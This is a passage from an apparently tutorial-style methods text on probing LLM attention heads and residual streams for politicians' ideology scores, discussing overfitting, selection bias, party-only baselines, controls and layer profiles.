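The best heads reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Much of each figure comes from the gap between the parties. Nourji's replication also gave 0.854 for Llama-2, along with 0.881 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.833 for Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

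To measure overfitting, Nourji compared the best head's correlation on the half of the lawmakers used for training with its correlation on the other half. The difference was 0.023 for Llama-2, 0.010 for Llama-3.1 and 0.019 for Qwen-2.5, so the penalty keeps overfitting small.

Using two halves is a cautious choice, because with ten folds each probe would train on about 497 lawmakers instead of 276 and would probably predict slightly better. The average also depends on the random division, and repeating the analysis with other divisions would show by how much. A correlation of 0.85 among 552 people has a standard error of roughly 0.01, and the three models differ by at most 0.015, so their order means little. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends multiplying the usual standard error by 1.4 when an AUC pools predictions from several folds instead of coming from a single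 held-out set.

The same held-out predictions both measure how good each head is and determine which of the 1,024 heads and which λ to report. The selected head is usually a good one that also benefited from chance on these particular lawmakers, so its correlation is slightly too high. With shuffled scores, which have no real relationship to the activations, the best head still reached a correlation of about 0.15.

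Using the test data to choose which layer to probe can inflate the reported results. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of neural networks trained on recordings of brain activity, compared this practice with choosing the layer on separate validation data. Using the test data raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine of the cases, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the model's output only because the layer was chosen on the test data.

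The inflation in Kim and colleagues' lawmaker results is probably much smaller. The ten best heads in Llama-2 all score between 0.837 and 0.854, so even if the top head came first by chance, a typical head in the group scores at most 0.017 lower. Which head is best is less certain than how well it scores. In Vicuna, for example, the top two heads differ by 0.0003.

Other studies avoid the problem by using separate data for selection and evaluation. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tuned λ on the training data alone and reported results on separate test data. Kim and colleagues based their probes on the ridge probes from that paper, which predict the locations of places and the dates of events. *PoolBench* (2026), which compares ways to combine activations, includes a method that uses the ten best heads, chosen on the training fold.

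With 552 lawmakers, a researcher could set aside 110 before fitting anything and choose the head and λ on the other 442. However, the test result would be less precise, because a correlation of 0.85 among 110 people has a standard error of about 0.026. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the procedure five times, setting aside a different fifth of the lawmakers each time. The probe that predicts each lawmaker's score then has a head and λ chosen without that score.

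### Averaging the predictions of several heads

Kim and colleagues also ranked the heads by their correlations and averaged the predictions of the best K.

| Heads averaged (K) | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.854 | 0.847 | 0.862 |
| 8 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| 32 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| 64 | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.881 |
| 128 | 0.863 | 0.857 | 0.877 |
| 256 | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.870 |
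| 512 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.863 |

When they later tested the probes on news outlets, they averaged the best 32 heads. Averaging raises the correlation by about 0.02, and averaging just eight heads gives nearly all of that gain.

Each head's prediction is the true score plus an error. If one head places a lawmaker too far left and another places the same lawmaker too far right, the errors partly cancel. Suppose every head's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two heads have correlation r. The variance of the averaged error is then

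σ² × (r + (1 − r)/K)

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. If r is 0.8, averaging eight heads lowers the variance to 0.825σ², averaging 32 lowers it to 0.806σ², and no number of heads can bring it below 0.8σ². The heads make similar errors because they all take their input from the same residual stream. They also share any error in the labels. If the published score for Ilhan Omar is too far right, as the previous section suggested, then every head that places her correctly will appear to place her too far left.

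The formula explains why the gain levels off. The later decline occurs because heads are added from best to worst. It is slow, and averaging half of all the heads in Llama-2 still gives 0.848, only 0.006 below the best head alone. Information that predicts the scores is therefore spread widely across the model rather than confined to a single "ideology head".

Weighting the heads equally is crude, but it adds no parameters to fit. A joint ridge regression on all 32 heads would have to fit 4,096 weights on only 276 lawmakers. Kim and colleagues evaluated the averages in another round of cross-validation, but they had picked the heads using all 552 lawmakers, so the selection problem applies to these figures too.

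### Linear against non-linear probes

If Kim and colleagues' version of the linear representation hypothesis is true, a more flexible probe will do no better than a linear one. They tested this with a small MLP, which computes several weighted sums of the 128 numbers, sets any negative sums to zero and takes a weighted sum of the results.

| Model | Best linear probe | Best non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
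| Llama-2 | 0.854 | 0.855 |
| Mistral | 0.846 | 0.838 |
| Vicuna | 0.861 | 0.872 |

The flexible probe gains 0.001 in Llama-2 and 0.011 in Vicuna, and loses 0.008 in Mistral. With a standard error of about 0.01, these differences are consistent with no advantage. A weighted sum of one head's activation therefore recovers the order of the scores about as well as this kind of network does.

The comparison is weaker evidence for linearity than it looks, because flexible probes need more data. A network with 256 hidden units, the width Gurnee and Tegmark used, has 33,281 weights when fitted to a single head, and each training half contains 276 lawmakers. A network fitted to so few examples might well miss a curved pattern in the activations. Gurnee and Tegmark's own comparison is more informative because each of their datasets had between about 20,000 and 40,000 names. Their non-linear probes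 improved R², the share of variance explained, by at most 0.02 across 18 combinations of model and dataset.

Spearman's correlation also hides one kind of non-linearity. Suppose a linear probe puts the lawmakers in the correct order but places the moderates too close together. A non-linear probe could correct the distances, but its Spearman correlation would be no higher because the order was already right. Comparing the two probes by R² would show the difference.

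Some researchers recommend non-linear probes from the start. *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention* (2024) replaces the linear probes on attention heads with MLPs, arguing that a linear probe does not fully capture how a model represents truthfulness. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* advises against using non-linear probes to rescue a weak result. It treats them as a diagnostic, on the view that something is wrong with the linear probe if a non-linear one clearly outperforms it. With a few hundred lawmakers, it is more sensible to use non-linear probes as a diagnostic.

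### Attention heads or the residual stream

The method of probing each attention head separately comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which searched Llama-type models for heads whose outputs distinguish true from false answers. It suits researchers who later want to change the model's behaviour, because they can alter only the few heads with the best probes. Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), builds on Kim and colleagues' method and justifies probing attention heads by their role in reasoning about context and adopting perspectives. That is plausible, but testing it would require training the same kind of probes on the MLP outputs.

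Gurnee and Tegmark, like Tam, probed the residual stream instead of individual attention heads. The residual stream includes the contributions of the MLPs, and with only 32 layers to choose from, rather than 1,024 heads, the best result is less likely to be due to luck. However, a probe on the residual stream is larger, with 4,096 weights for Llama-2-7b-chat, or about 15 for each of the 276 lawmakers in a training half. Without a regularization penalty, such a probe can fit any set of scores perfectly.

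*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* treats any measure of separation as unreliable when the data have more dimensions than examples, unless the researchers shrink the weights or compute the measure on held-out data. Tam had about 46 tweets per weight, but the AUC still fell from 0.945 to 0.935 under cross-validation.

A researcher with data on few lawmakers can still fit a probe to the residual stream by first reducing the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Gurnee and Tegmark did this to check that their probes had not merely memorised the data. As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They concluded that the model represents space and time explicitly, and that most of the probe's weights convert the model's coordinates into degrees and years.

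### The last token or an average over tokens

In a language model of this type, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the opening words of Kim and colleagues' prompt produce identical activations for every lawmaker. An average over the whole prompt would include these activations, along with those for the name, whose tokens differ in number and spelling from person to person. The final "that" avoids both problems because it comes after both mentions of the name and is the same word each time.

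Gurnee and Tegmark read the activation at the last token of each name. Asking the model for the location or date, or hinting at which country or city a place was in, made little difference to the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name clearly lowered it. For newspaper headlines, the probe did better when they added a full stop and read the activation there instead of at the last word, perhaps because the model gathers information about a sentence where it ends.

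Averaging activations over tokens makes more sense for longer texts, where political content can appear anywhere. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026), for example, averages the residual stream over all tokens to train probes that recognise statements attributed to particular parties. Direct comparisons do not show that averaging is generally better. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), linear probes on averaged activations did no better than probes on the last token in two large models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a variant that estimates the direction from averaged activations and scores a text by its highest-scoring token, and this never did better than using the last token. PoolBench defines 19 ways of combining tokens, including an average over names alone, so a researcher who tries many of them faces the same selection problem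 as with heads.

### Names or written text

A prompt with a name tests what the model associates with a person, while a prompt with a tweet tests what it can extract from the words. Kim and colleagues keep the wording constant, so the probe cannot succeed by recognising topics or style, but this limits the data to one example per lawmaker. Running several templates for each name would add examples but not lawmakers, and all the prompts for one person would have to stay in the same half of the train-test split. Otherwise the probe could recognise the name from its training data.

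Tweets provide far more examples, but they need the same precaution. If a Republican member of Congress always signs off with the same slogan, a probe can learn to associate that slogan with Republicans. Keeping all of an author's tweets on one side of the split prevents this. The labels are also noisier, because many tweets have no political content. Tam gives the example of Senator Rand Paul's yearly "Happy Festivus" message, which is still labelled Republican.

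### Scores or parties, ranks or distances

Tam's probe is a logistic regression that predicts the probability that a text comes from a Republican. Party labels are available for people who have never cast a roll-call vote, but they give Susan Collins and Mike Lee the same value, and an independent such as Bernie Sanders has no obvious label. DW-NOMINATE scores also vary within each party, so a regression on them can learn those differences. It may not, because most of the reduction in squared error comes from getting the large gap between the parties right.

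For a regression, the main alternative to Spearman's correlation is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average score. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than predicting the average for everyone. In the ridge example, the held-out predictions for Clark and Davis have an R² of 0.80 with λ = 0 and 0.91 with λ = 1. Their Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases, because Clark comes out to the left of Davis each time.

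Kim and colleagues report both measures. Mistral had the highest R² (0.832, compared with 0.830 for Vicuna and 0.821 for Llama-2) but the lowest Spearman's correlation. The choice of measure can also change which heads rank highest. Zhang's *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the thesis, ranks heads by R², so it may have intervened on different heads from those Kim and colleagues would have picked.

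R² is the stricter test when the probe should reproduce the DW-NOMINATE scale itself. Spearman's correlation is better for testing transfer to a scale with other units, such as slant ratings, where we have no reason to expect the predicted distances to match.

### A checklist for repeating the experiment

- Save the exact prompt, including the labels for the user's and the assistant's turns, and note the version and date of the ideology scores.
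- Before fitting any probe, set aside a final test set with members of both parties, or plan a nested cross-validation.
- Choose λ, the head and the number of heads to average on the remaining lawmakers only. Use the final test set once, after fixing all three.
- Keep every prompt or text from the same person on the same side of each split.
- Repeat the random split at least ten times and report the spread as well as the average.
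- Report Spearman's correlation and R², both for all lawmakers and within each party.
- Fit a non-linear probe on the same splits and compare it with the linear one by R² too.
- Publish the held-out prediction for each lawmaker, so that others can compare the predictions with a different scale without running the model again.

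## Checking the result against party, name and chance

The best attention heads predict held-out lawmakers' DW-NOMINATE scores with a rank correlation of about 0.85. Their activations may encode a fairly detailed picture of each politician's views, but the probes could also be detecting party membership, a cue in the name itself, or a published score that the model saw in training. Luck could also contribute, because each figure comes from the best of 1,024 probes, but its effect turns out to be small. Party could account for most of the correlation.

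### Shuffled scores

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of chance by shuffling the 552 scores among the lawmakers and refitting every probe. With the shuffled scores, the best head's held-out correlation was 0.152 in Llama-2, 0.140 in Mistral and 0.156 in Vicuna.

Picking the best of 1,024 useless probes, one per attention head, should give a correlation of about 0.14 by chance. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of n items has a standard error of 1/√(n − 1), or 0.060 for the 276 lawmakers in each half of the data. Averaging the two halves reduces it to 0.043. The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 standard errors above zero, and 3.2 × 0.043 is 0.14. The calculation is rough because neither the heads nor the halves are independent. Heads that read the same residual stream amount to fewer than 1,024 separate tries, which lowers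 the expected maximum. Chance errors in the two halves tend to go in the same direction, because each half is used to train the probe tested on the other, and this raises the expected maximum.

Nourji reports that shuffling the scores brought the correlations down to about zero, which is plausible if the figure describes typical heads rather than the best one. With shuffled scores, rankings of the heads from different sets of politicians correlated at less than 0.25, whereas with real scores, the ranking for the 116th Congress correlated at 0.95 or more with those for three earlier Congresses.

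Chance correlations stay this small only on held-out data. An ordinary regression with 128 weights and 276 lawmakers would explain about 128/276, or 46%, of the variance in shuffled scores on its own training data, a correlation of 0.68. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) reports a more extreme case, using probes that separate prompts on topics politically sensitive in China from matched prompts on other topics. With shuffled labels, the probes were 100% accurate on their training data but only about 50% accurate under cross-validation. With the real labels, cross-validated accuracy was 73–100%, depending on the model.

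### Why control tasks say little about lawmakers

Shuffling resembles Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gives words random labels, but it tests something different. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Selectivity was 26.0 points for their linear probe and 4.5 for their small neural network.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probes were more accurate because each word's identity is easier to recover from that layer.

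Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. By this definition, Llama-2's best head has a selectivity of 0.854 − 0.152 = 0.70. This confirms only that the held-out result isn't luck, because no lawmaker appears in both halves and the control score is therefore near chance whatever the probe has learned. A probe that had learned only party would have equally high selectivity.

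*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more basic objection to control tasks. Its method, which trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on a random-label task, 19.8 points below its score on the real task. By that measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on a random task comes from the probe alone. Activations encode which word the model is reading, and the probe needs that information to look up a random label.

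### Cubed and sine-transformed scores

Kim and colleagues also checked whether the heads contain so much information that a linear probe could fit any systematic label. They replaced each score y with y³ in one test and with sin(10y) in another.

Cubing preserves the order of the scores but changes the distances between them. Scores of 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.008 and 0.064, so moderates end up closer together, while 0.6 and 0.8 move farther apart, to 0.216 and 0.512. The sine also changes the order. Democrats at −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 get −0.14, 0.76 and 0.96, and Republicans at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 get the same numbers with the signs reversed.

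| Label | Best-head ρ, three models | Best-head R² | Estimated R² from party alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.846–0.861 | 0.821–0.832 | 0.90 |
| y³ | 0.841–0.860 | 0.601–0.626 | 0.56 |
| sin(10y) | 0.534–0.558 | 0.260–0.303 | 0.21 |
| Shuffled | 0.140–0.156 | 0.012–0.025 | 0 |

The last column is a new estimate, not a published result. It describes a predictor that knows each lawmaker's party and guesses the party's average. With party averages of −m and +m and a standard deviation of s within each party, the R² of this predictor on the original scores is

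R² = m²/(m² + s²)

A gap of 0.8 between the parties makes m 0.4. The first-term House Democrats of 2019 had a standard deviation of 0.13, and using that for both parties gives 0.4²/(0.4² + 0.13²) = 0.16/0.177 = 0.90. The other two values also assume that scores within each party are normally distributed.

Kim and colleagues stress that the rank correlation holds up when lawmakers' scores are cubed, while R² drops from about 0.8 to 0.6. R² drops even more for the party-only predictor, because cubing stretches the differences within each party relative to the gap between the parties. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the activations track the original distances between lawmakers.

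Party also explains why probes reach 0.55 on the sine labels instead of 0.15. Most Democrats still get positive values and most Republicans negative ones, so some of the gap between the parties remains. An R² of 0.21 corresponds to a correlation of 0.46, which is most of the correlation the best heads achieve. A stricter test would use a transformation that gives the two parties the same average.

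### The party-only baseline

On the original scores, the party-only predictor has an estimated R² of 0.90, higher than any of the best heads. This estimate depends on the spread of scores within the parties, but it would fall to 0.82 only if that spread were about 0.19 instead of 0.13. The comparison is slightly unfair to the probe, because each lawmaker's party has to be inferred from a name.

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports a party-only baseline or a within-party correlation for their probes. The published values of ρ are enough to estimate both measures if the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap in either the true scores or the predictions. The figures below are again new calculations.

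Lawmakers' ranks, spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1, have a variance of 1/12. Democrats fill the lower half, with an average rank of 0.25, and Republicans the upper half, with an average of 0.75. Each party's average is 0.25 from the middle, so the difference between the parties contributes 0.25² = 1/16 to the variance, or three quarters of the total. Differences within the parties contribute the remaining quarter.

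A predictor that gives every Democrat one value and every Republican another has a rank correlation with the true scores of

ρ = √(3/4) = √3/2 ≈ 0.866

This is already higher than the best single head in each of Kim and colleagues' models.

A probe gives every lawmaker a different value, so a different formula applies. If r is the average within-party correlation, then

ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

Separating the parties correctly contributes 0.75 to ρ, and ordering the politicians perfectly within both parties adds only another 0.25. The same pattern holds for the four invented politicians from the first section, but with so few people the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The probe reversed the Democrats (−1) and ordered the Republicans correctly (+1), so r was 0 and ρ was 0.8.

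Guessing from party alone scores 0.866, while a probe that orders members randomly within each party scores 0.75. The probe scores lower because the guess leaves members of a party tied, and Spearman's correlation penalises a random order more than ties. A probe can therefore score below 0.866 and still contain information about differences within parties.

Solving the formula for r gives these estimates.

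| Predictions | ρ | Implied within-party correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, best head | 0.846 | 0.38 |
| Llama-2, best head | 0.854 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2, 32 heads averaged | 0.870 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1, best head (Nourji) | 0.881 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna, 32 heads averaged | 0.885 | 0.54 |

The assumption of equal parties matters little, since a 55–45 split only lowers the 0.75 to 0.743. The true scores are probably close to fully separated too, since DW-NOMINATE shows no overlap between the parties in the Senate of the 116th Congress. Full separation of the predictions is the least certain assumption. Each 1% of members whom the probe places at random on the wrong side lowers the 0.75 by 0.015, and the order within the parties must then be better than the table suggests to produce the same ρ. The estimates of r are also imprecise, because an error of 0.01 in ρ becomes an error of 0.04 in r.

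Even so, 0.42 is too large to be due to chance. By the same reasoning as for shuffled scores, the best of 1,024 heads would reach about 0.14 if none of them held within-party information. The probes seem to capture differences among members of the same party, but only moderately well.

Kim and colleagues have published their code and data, so calculating the real within-party correlations would take little work. A further check could copy the control used in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies when a model's intermediate reasoning states lead to a correct answer. Because success depends partly on how early in the reasoning a state comes, the paper shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which leaves the effect of position intact. All 50 of its main probes still beat this control.

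The equivalent test for Congress shuffles the scores among Democrats and, separately, among Republicans. A probe could still learn party from the shuffled data but nothing finer. If every head separated the parties perfectly, the best one should reach about 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.78 on the shuffled scores. A clearly higher result on the actual scores would reflect real differences within the parties. Alternatively, the probe could be trained and tested on one party at a time, which removes the party gap.

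### Asking the model directly

O'Hagan and Schein, who asked GPT-3.5 to place senators rather than using a probe, did report correlations within each party. The model's scores, averaged over lists of senators in different orders, correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. O'Hagan and Schein say that much of the overall correlation comes from how easy it is to separate the parties.

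*Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, by Patrick Wu and colleagues, had GPT-3.5 compare senators instead of scoring them. It judged all 5,151 possible pairs of senators in the 116th Congress three times each. A Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players from game results, then gave each senator a position λ, where λᵢ − λⱼ is the log-odds that senator i is judged more conservative than senator j. The positions correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 overall, 0.838 among Democrats and 0.649 among Republicans.

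These within-party figures are well above the 0.38–0.54 estimated for the probes, but the comparison favours the chatbot. GPT-3.5 is a much larger model than Llama-2-7b, and the chatbot studies cover only senators, about whom far more has been written than about most House members. Wu and colleagues also put each senator's party and state in the prompt, so their overall figure doesn't test whether the model can identify a senator's party. A fair comparison would require prompting Llama-2 itself to place the same 552 people.

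Wu and colleagues also show that an overall correlation is weak evidence of what a scale measures. Their separate scale for support of gun control correlated with their ideology scale at −0.943 across all senators, but only at −0.570 among Democrats and −0.684 among Republicans. Bernie Sanders was the most liberal senator on the ideology scale but in the middle of the Democrats on gun control. The two parties are so far apart that almost any measure that divides them will correlate strongly with DW-NOMINATE.

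Some newer work avoids the gap between the US parties. *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* had several models compare US federal agencies, which don't belong to a party. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of them, placed the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board among the most liberal, and its scores had the highest correlation with an existing measure of how people perceive the agencies. Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 only the names and countries of European parties, and the resulting positions matched expert and crowd assessments more closely than they matched the parties' manifestos. They conclude that the model captures a party's reputation more than the content of its policies. If the same is true of lawmakers, a probe's errors should correlate with the difference between a politician's reputation and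 voting record.

### The same names in a non-political prompt

Kim and colleagues mention politics in their prompt and ask for a statement, so the activations could reflect the model preparing to generate a statement as that politician. Nourji tested this with a name-only control, instructing the model to reverse the letters of the politician's name and output nothing else. Nourji then trained probes on the resulting activations using the real DW-NOMINATE scores.

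| Best head, 116th Congress | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political prompt | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Letter-reversal prompt | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Most of the correlation survives in a task that has nothing to do with politics, but the surviving correlation could come from party alone. Llama-2's 0.771 is only slightly above the 0.75 that the formula gives for separating the parties. The other two values are below 0.75, and a probe with no information about differences within each party would produce them if it placed about 4–5% of members in the wrong party. If this explanation is right, the model can retrieve a politician's party from the name alone, and the political prompt brings out some of the differences within each party. Correlations within each party would test this.

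Nourji interprets the control as evidence that the model associates a name with a party, a public profile or a reputation even when the prompt doesn't call for it. The name itself may also help prediction by indicating gender. If 40% of one party's members are women and 10% of the other's, roughly the proportions in the 116th Congress, then a predictor that uses only gender reaches a rank correlation of about 0.3. Surnames that suggest an ethnic background would add to this.

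Cues in the names are unlikely to explain the whole result. Simple guesses at party would have to be right about 90% of the time to reach a correlation of 0.69, and few people could do that from unfamiliar names. The model's knowledge of the politicians more plausibly explains most of the correlation. A regression on the letters of the names, without a language model, would measure how much the cues contribute. Nourji suggests using the names of people who are not politicians as another control.

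The drop from the political prompt to the letter-reversal prompt is harder to interpret, because the prompts differ in more than their subject. The political prompt contains the name twice and ends in the middle of a sentence about the person. The letter-reversal prompt contains the name once and ends just before the model has to output the name's last letter, so the activations at that point may mostly encode spelling.

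*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that wording alone can have large effects on probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task texts. Directions computed from the same pair on different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), while directions from different pairs had a cosine of only 0.37. The choice of pair also determined whether the probe's score appeared to rise or fall with model size. A direction with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial part of the published scores, because the two kinds of text differed in superficial ways.

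The lawmaker probes may be less sensitive to wording than Noël's directions, because they are regressions on hundreds of scored politicians, while Noël's directions are differences between averages. But Kim and colleagues used only one political template, and Nourji used one political and one non-political template. The rankings of heads under Nourji's two templates correlate at only 0.48–0.62. Nourji takes this as a sign that political framing adds something beyond the name, but the ranking under a second non-political template might differ just as much from the ranking under the first. Testing five political and five non-political templates, all with the name in the same position and the same final word, would separate the effect of political framing from the effect of wording.

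### Recalled scores or inferred positions

Voteview publishes its scores online, and Kim and colleagues accept that the scores are probably in the models' training data. A probe might therefore be reading out memorised scores. But if a model had stored the exact scores and the probe could read them, the correlation within each party would be close to 1, and it is around 0.5. The model could still have memorised roughly where some of the scores fall.

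The chatbot studies offer indirect evidence. GPT-3.5 can correctly describe the existing ideology measures, so its training data must have covered them, but its placements differ consistently from DW-NOMINATE. Mitch McConnell is the 38th most conservative senator by DW-NOMINATE and the second most conservative in GPT-3.5's placements. Chuck Grassley moves from 48th to 8th and Lindsey Graham from 45th to 11th. Nine of the ten largest differences involve Republicans, and Wu and colleagues link them to the senators' public stances on Donald Trump and his nominees.

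GPT-3.5's placements also correlated with ratings from 1,110 political activists, at 0.621 with DW-NOMINATE and campaign-finance scores held constant. DW-NOMINATE correlated with the activists' ratings at 0.441 with GPT-3.5's placements and campaign-finance scores held constant. A model that only recited DW-NOMINATE scores would show no correlation with the activists' ratings once those scores were held constant. Anyone with access to Kim and colleagues' data could run the same analysis on the probe's predictions.

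Events after a model's training data ends are a cleaner test, because the model cannot have memorized them. GPT-3.5's data ended in September 2021, and in June 2022 the Senate passed a gun safety law with the votes of 15 Republicans. Wu and colleagues' gun-control scale helped to predict which Republicans voted for it, even after accounting for DW-NOMINATE. However, the training data probably included earlier statements by the same senators.

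Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, removed the names and asked models to place individual tweets by members of Congress between left and right. The set included 899 tweets posted after GPT-4's training cutoff and rated by 597 people. The best models agreed closely with those ratings, including within each party. In a second test, the average placement of 100 tweets per senator correlated strongly with roll-call scores for the 117th Congress. Language models can evidently infer a position from what a politician writes, but this doesn't prove that a probe on a bare name relies on similar inferences.

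The most direct test would use politicians who entered Congress after the model's training data ended. Llama-2's cutoff is September 2022, so its training data cannot include a DW-NOMINATE score for anyone first elected that November. Some of these newcomers were already well known as state legislators or candidates. If the probe orders them about as well as it orders equally prominent incumbents, it doesn't depend on memorised scores.

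Testing on new members is also harder than testing on a random half of the same Congress, where ideology has all the same correlates as in the training half. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) illustrates the difference with probes trained to predict how well language learners write. On held-out texts from the same collections, the probes beat a baseline by 0.141 on a scale of agreement with human graders. On texts from other collections, their advantage shrank to 0.043, apparently because they had learned to rely on correlates such as topic and language.

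Several tests together could separate the explanations.

| Test | If the model recalls scores | If it knows the person's reputation | If it uses cues in the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known newcomers without a score before the cutoff | Poor order | Good order | Weak order |
| Invented names | No pattern | No pattern | Predictions vary with gender and ethnic background |
| Ilhan Omar and the other "Squad" members | Near the middle of the Democrats | On the left edge | No particular position |
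| Name changed to one with similar associations | Prediction collapses | Prediction collapses | Prediction barely changes |

Researchers should compare rankings within each party, because predicting the newcomers' positions from party alone would already give a correlation of about 0.75.

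## Finding the layers that carry the signal

Linear probes can first recover a politician's position roughly a third to a half of the way through the network. Kim and colleagues find attention heads that predict it well from about layer 10 of 32, and the accuracy of Tam's tweet probe levels off around layer 14. These results come from different kinds of layer profile, and a good score at a given layer means something different in each.

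### How to make and read a layer profile

A layer profile shows how well a probe does at each depth. For the residual stream, researchers fit one probe per layer to the full vector at a chosen token and plot their scores as a curve. For attention heads, they fit one probe per head and show the results in a grid with one row per layer. Kim and colleagues shade this grid by held-out Spearman correlation and sort the heads in each row from best to worst, so a column doesn't follow one head from layer to layer. The length of the dark part of a row shows whether a few heads in that layer carry the information or most of them do.

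The two kinds of profile differ because the residual stream keeps what every earlier layer added, while a head's output is only part of what one layer adds. Suppose a few heads in layers 10 to 14 copy a senator's ideology to the last token. Head probes would do well in those layers, while residual-stream probes would improve across them and then stay accurate up to layer 32, unless later layers cancelled or obscured the information.

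Later heads can also score well without adding new information. A head can attend to the current token, so a head in layer 26 can read information about ideology that layer 14 has already added there. A high score therefore shows that the information passes through a head, but not whether that head brought it to the token. The flat part of a residual-stream curve is similarly ambiguous, but the rise shows the depth at which the information first became linearly readable at that token.

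The starting vector of "that" is the same for every lawmaker, so a probe trained on it cannot do better than chance. A higher score would point to an error in the code. When comparing studies, it helps to check how each one numbers its layers. Kim and colleagues count from 1 and Tam counts from 0, so the same number may refer to neighbouring layers.

### The head maps for lawmakers

In all three models that Kim and colleagues studied, many or most heads in layers 10 to 20 correlate at around 0.8 with the DW-NOMINATE scores. The ten best heads are distributed as follows:

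| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the best head | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| Top-ten heads in layers 11–18 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Top-ten heads in layers 20–29 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Vicuna seems to peak later than the other two models, but the position of its peak is uncertain. Its best head, in layer 24, beats one in layer 17 by only 0.002, much less than the standard error of about 0.01. The number of late heads in its top ten is somewhat better evidence that it differs from the other two, though all ten scores lie within 0.012 of each other.

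The four top-ten heads that Llama-2 and Vicuna share are head 26 in layer 14, head 11 in layer 16, head 20 in layer 17 and head 5 in layer 26. Two random sets of ten heads out of 1,024 would share 0.1 heads on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. Vicuna's further training on conversations apparently left the role of these heads intact. Mistral shares none of its top ten with Llama-2, but this is uninformative because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and head 11 in one model does not correspond to head 11 in a model trained separately. Such models can only be compared by layer, and only roughly.

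The maps mostly show where the model's activations reveal party. By the formula from the previous section, ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r, a head that separates the parties perfectly needs a within-party correlation of only 0.2 to reach ρ = 0.8. A map of within-party correlations could look different. For instance, the signal might first appear in later layers if the model retrieves a senator's party before any finer detail. Such a map could be made from each head's existing held-out predictions.

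### Tweets, layer by layer

Tam trained a logistic regression at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict a tweet author's party from the residual stream activation at the tweet's last token. The dataset contained 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. The AUCs below come from five-fold cross-validation.

| Layer | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.53–0.70 |
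| 5–13 | 0.67–0.89 |
| 14 | above 0.92 |
| 18 | 0.935 |
| Last | about 0.945 |

The paper reports an AUC of 0.945 twice, once for cross-validation at the deepest layer and once for layer 18 when the probe is evaluated on the tweets it was trained on.

Tam describes layers 0 to 4 as near chance, but an AUC of 0.70 is far from chance with about 38,000 tweets in each test fold. Tam attributes what these layers achieve to surface features of the wording and claims that an abstract political representation forms in layers 5 to 13. At layer 0, however, the last token's vector contains almost no information about the rest of the tweet, because attention has had little or no opportunity to bring it there. The rise in AUC after the early layers could therefore reflect information about the words reaching the last token, rather than the model forming a representation of their political meaning.

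A baseline probe trained on the average of a tweet's starting token vectors would help separate these explanations, because it would have access to the words but not their order or context. If it reached an AUC of 0.90, most of the rise would be due to transport. If it reached 0.75, the middle layers would be adding something that the words alone don't provide.

From layer 14 on, the probe directions from different folds are also similar, with cosines near or above 0.90. Some of this agreement arises because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their tweets.

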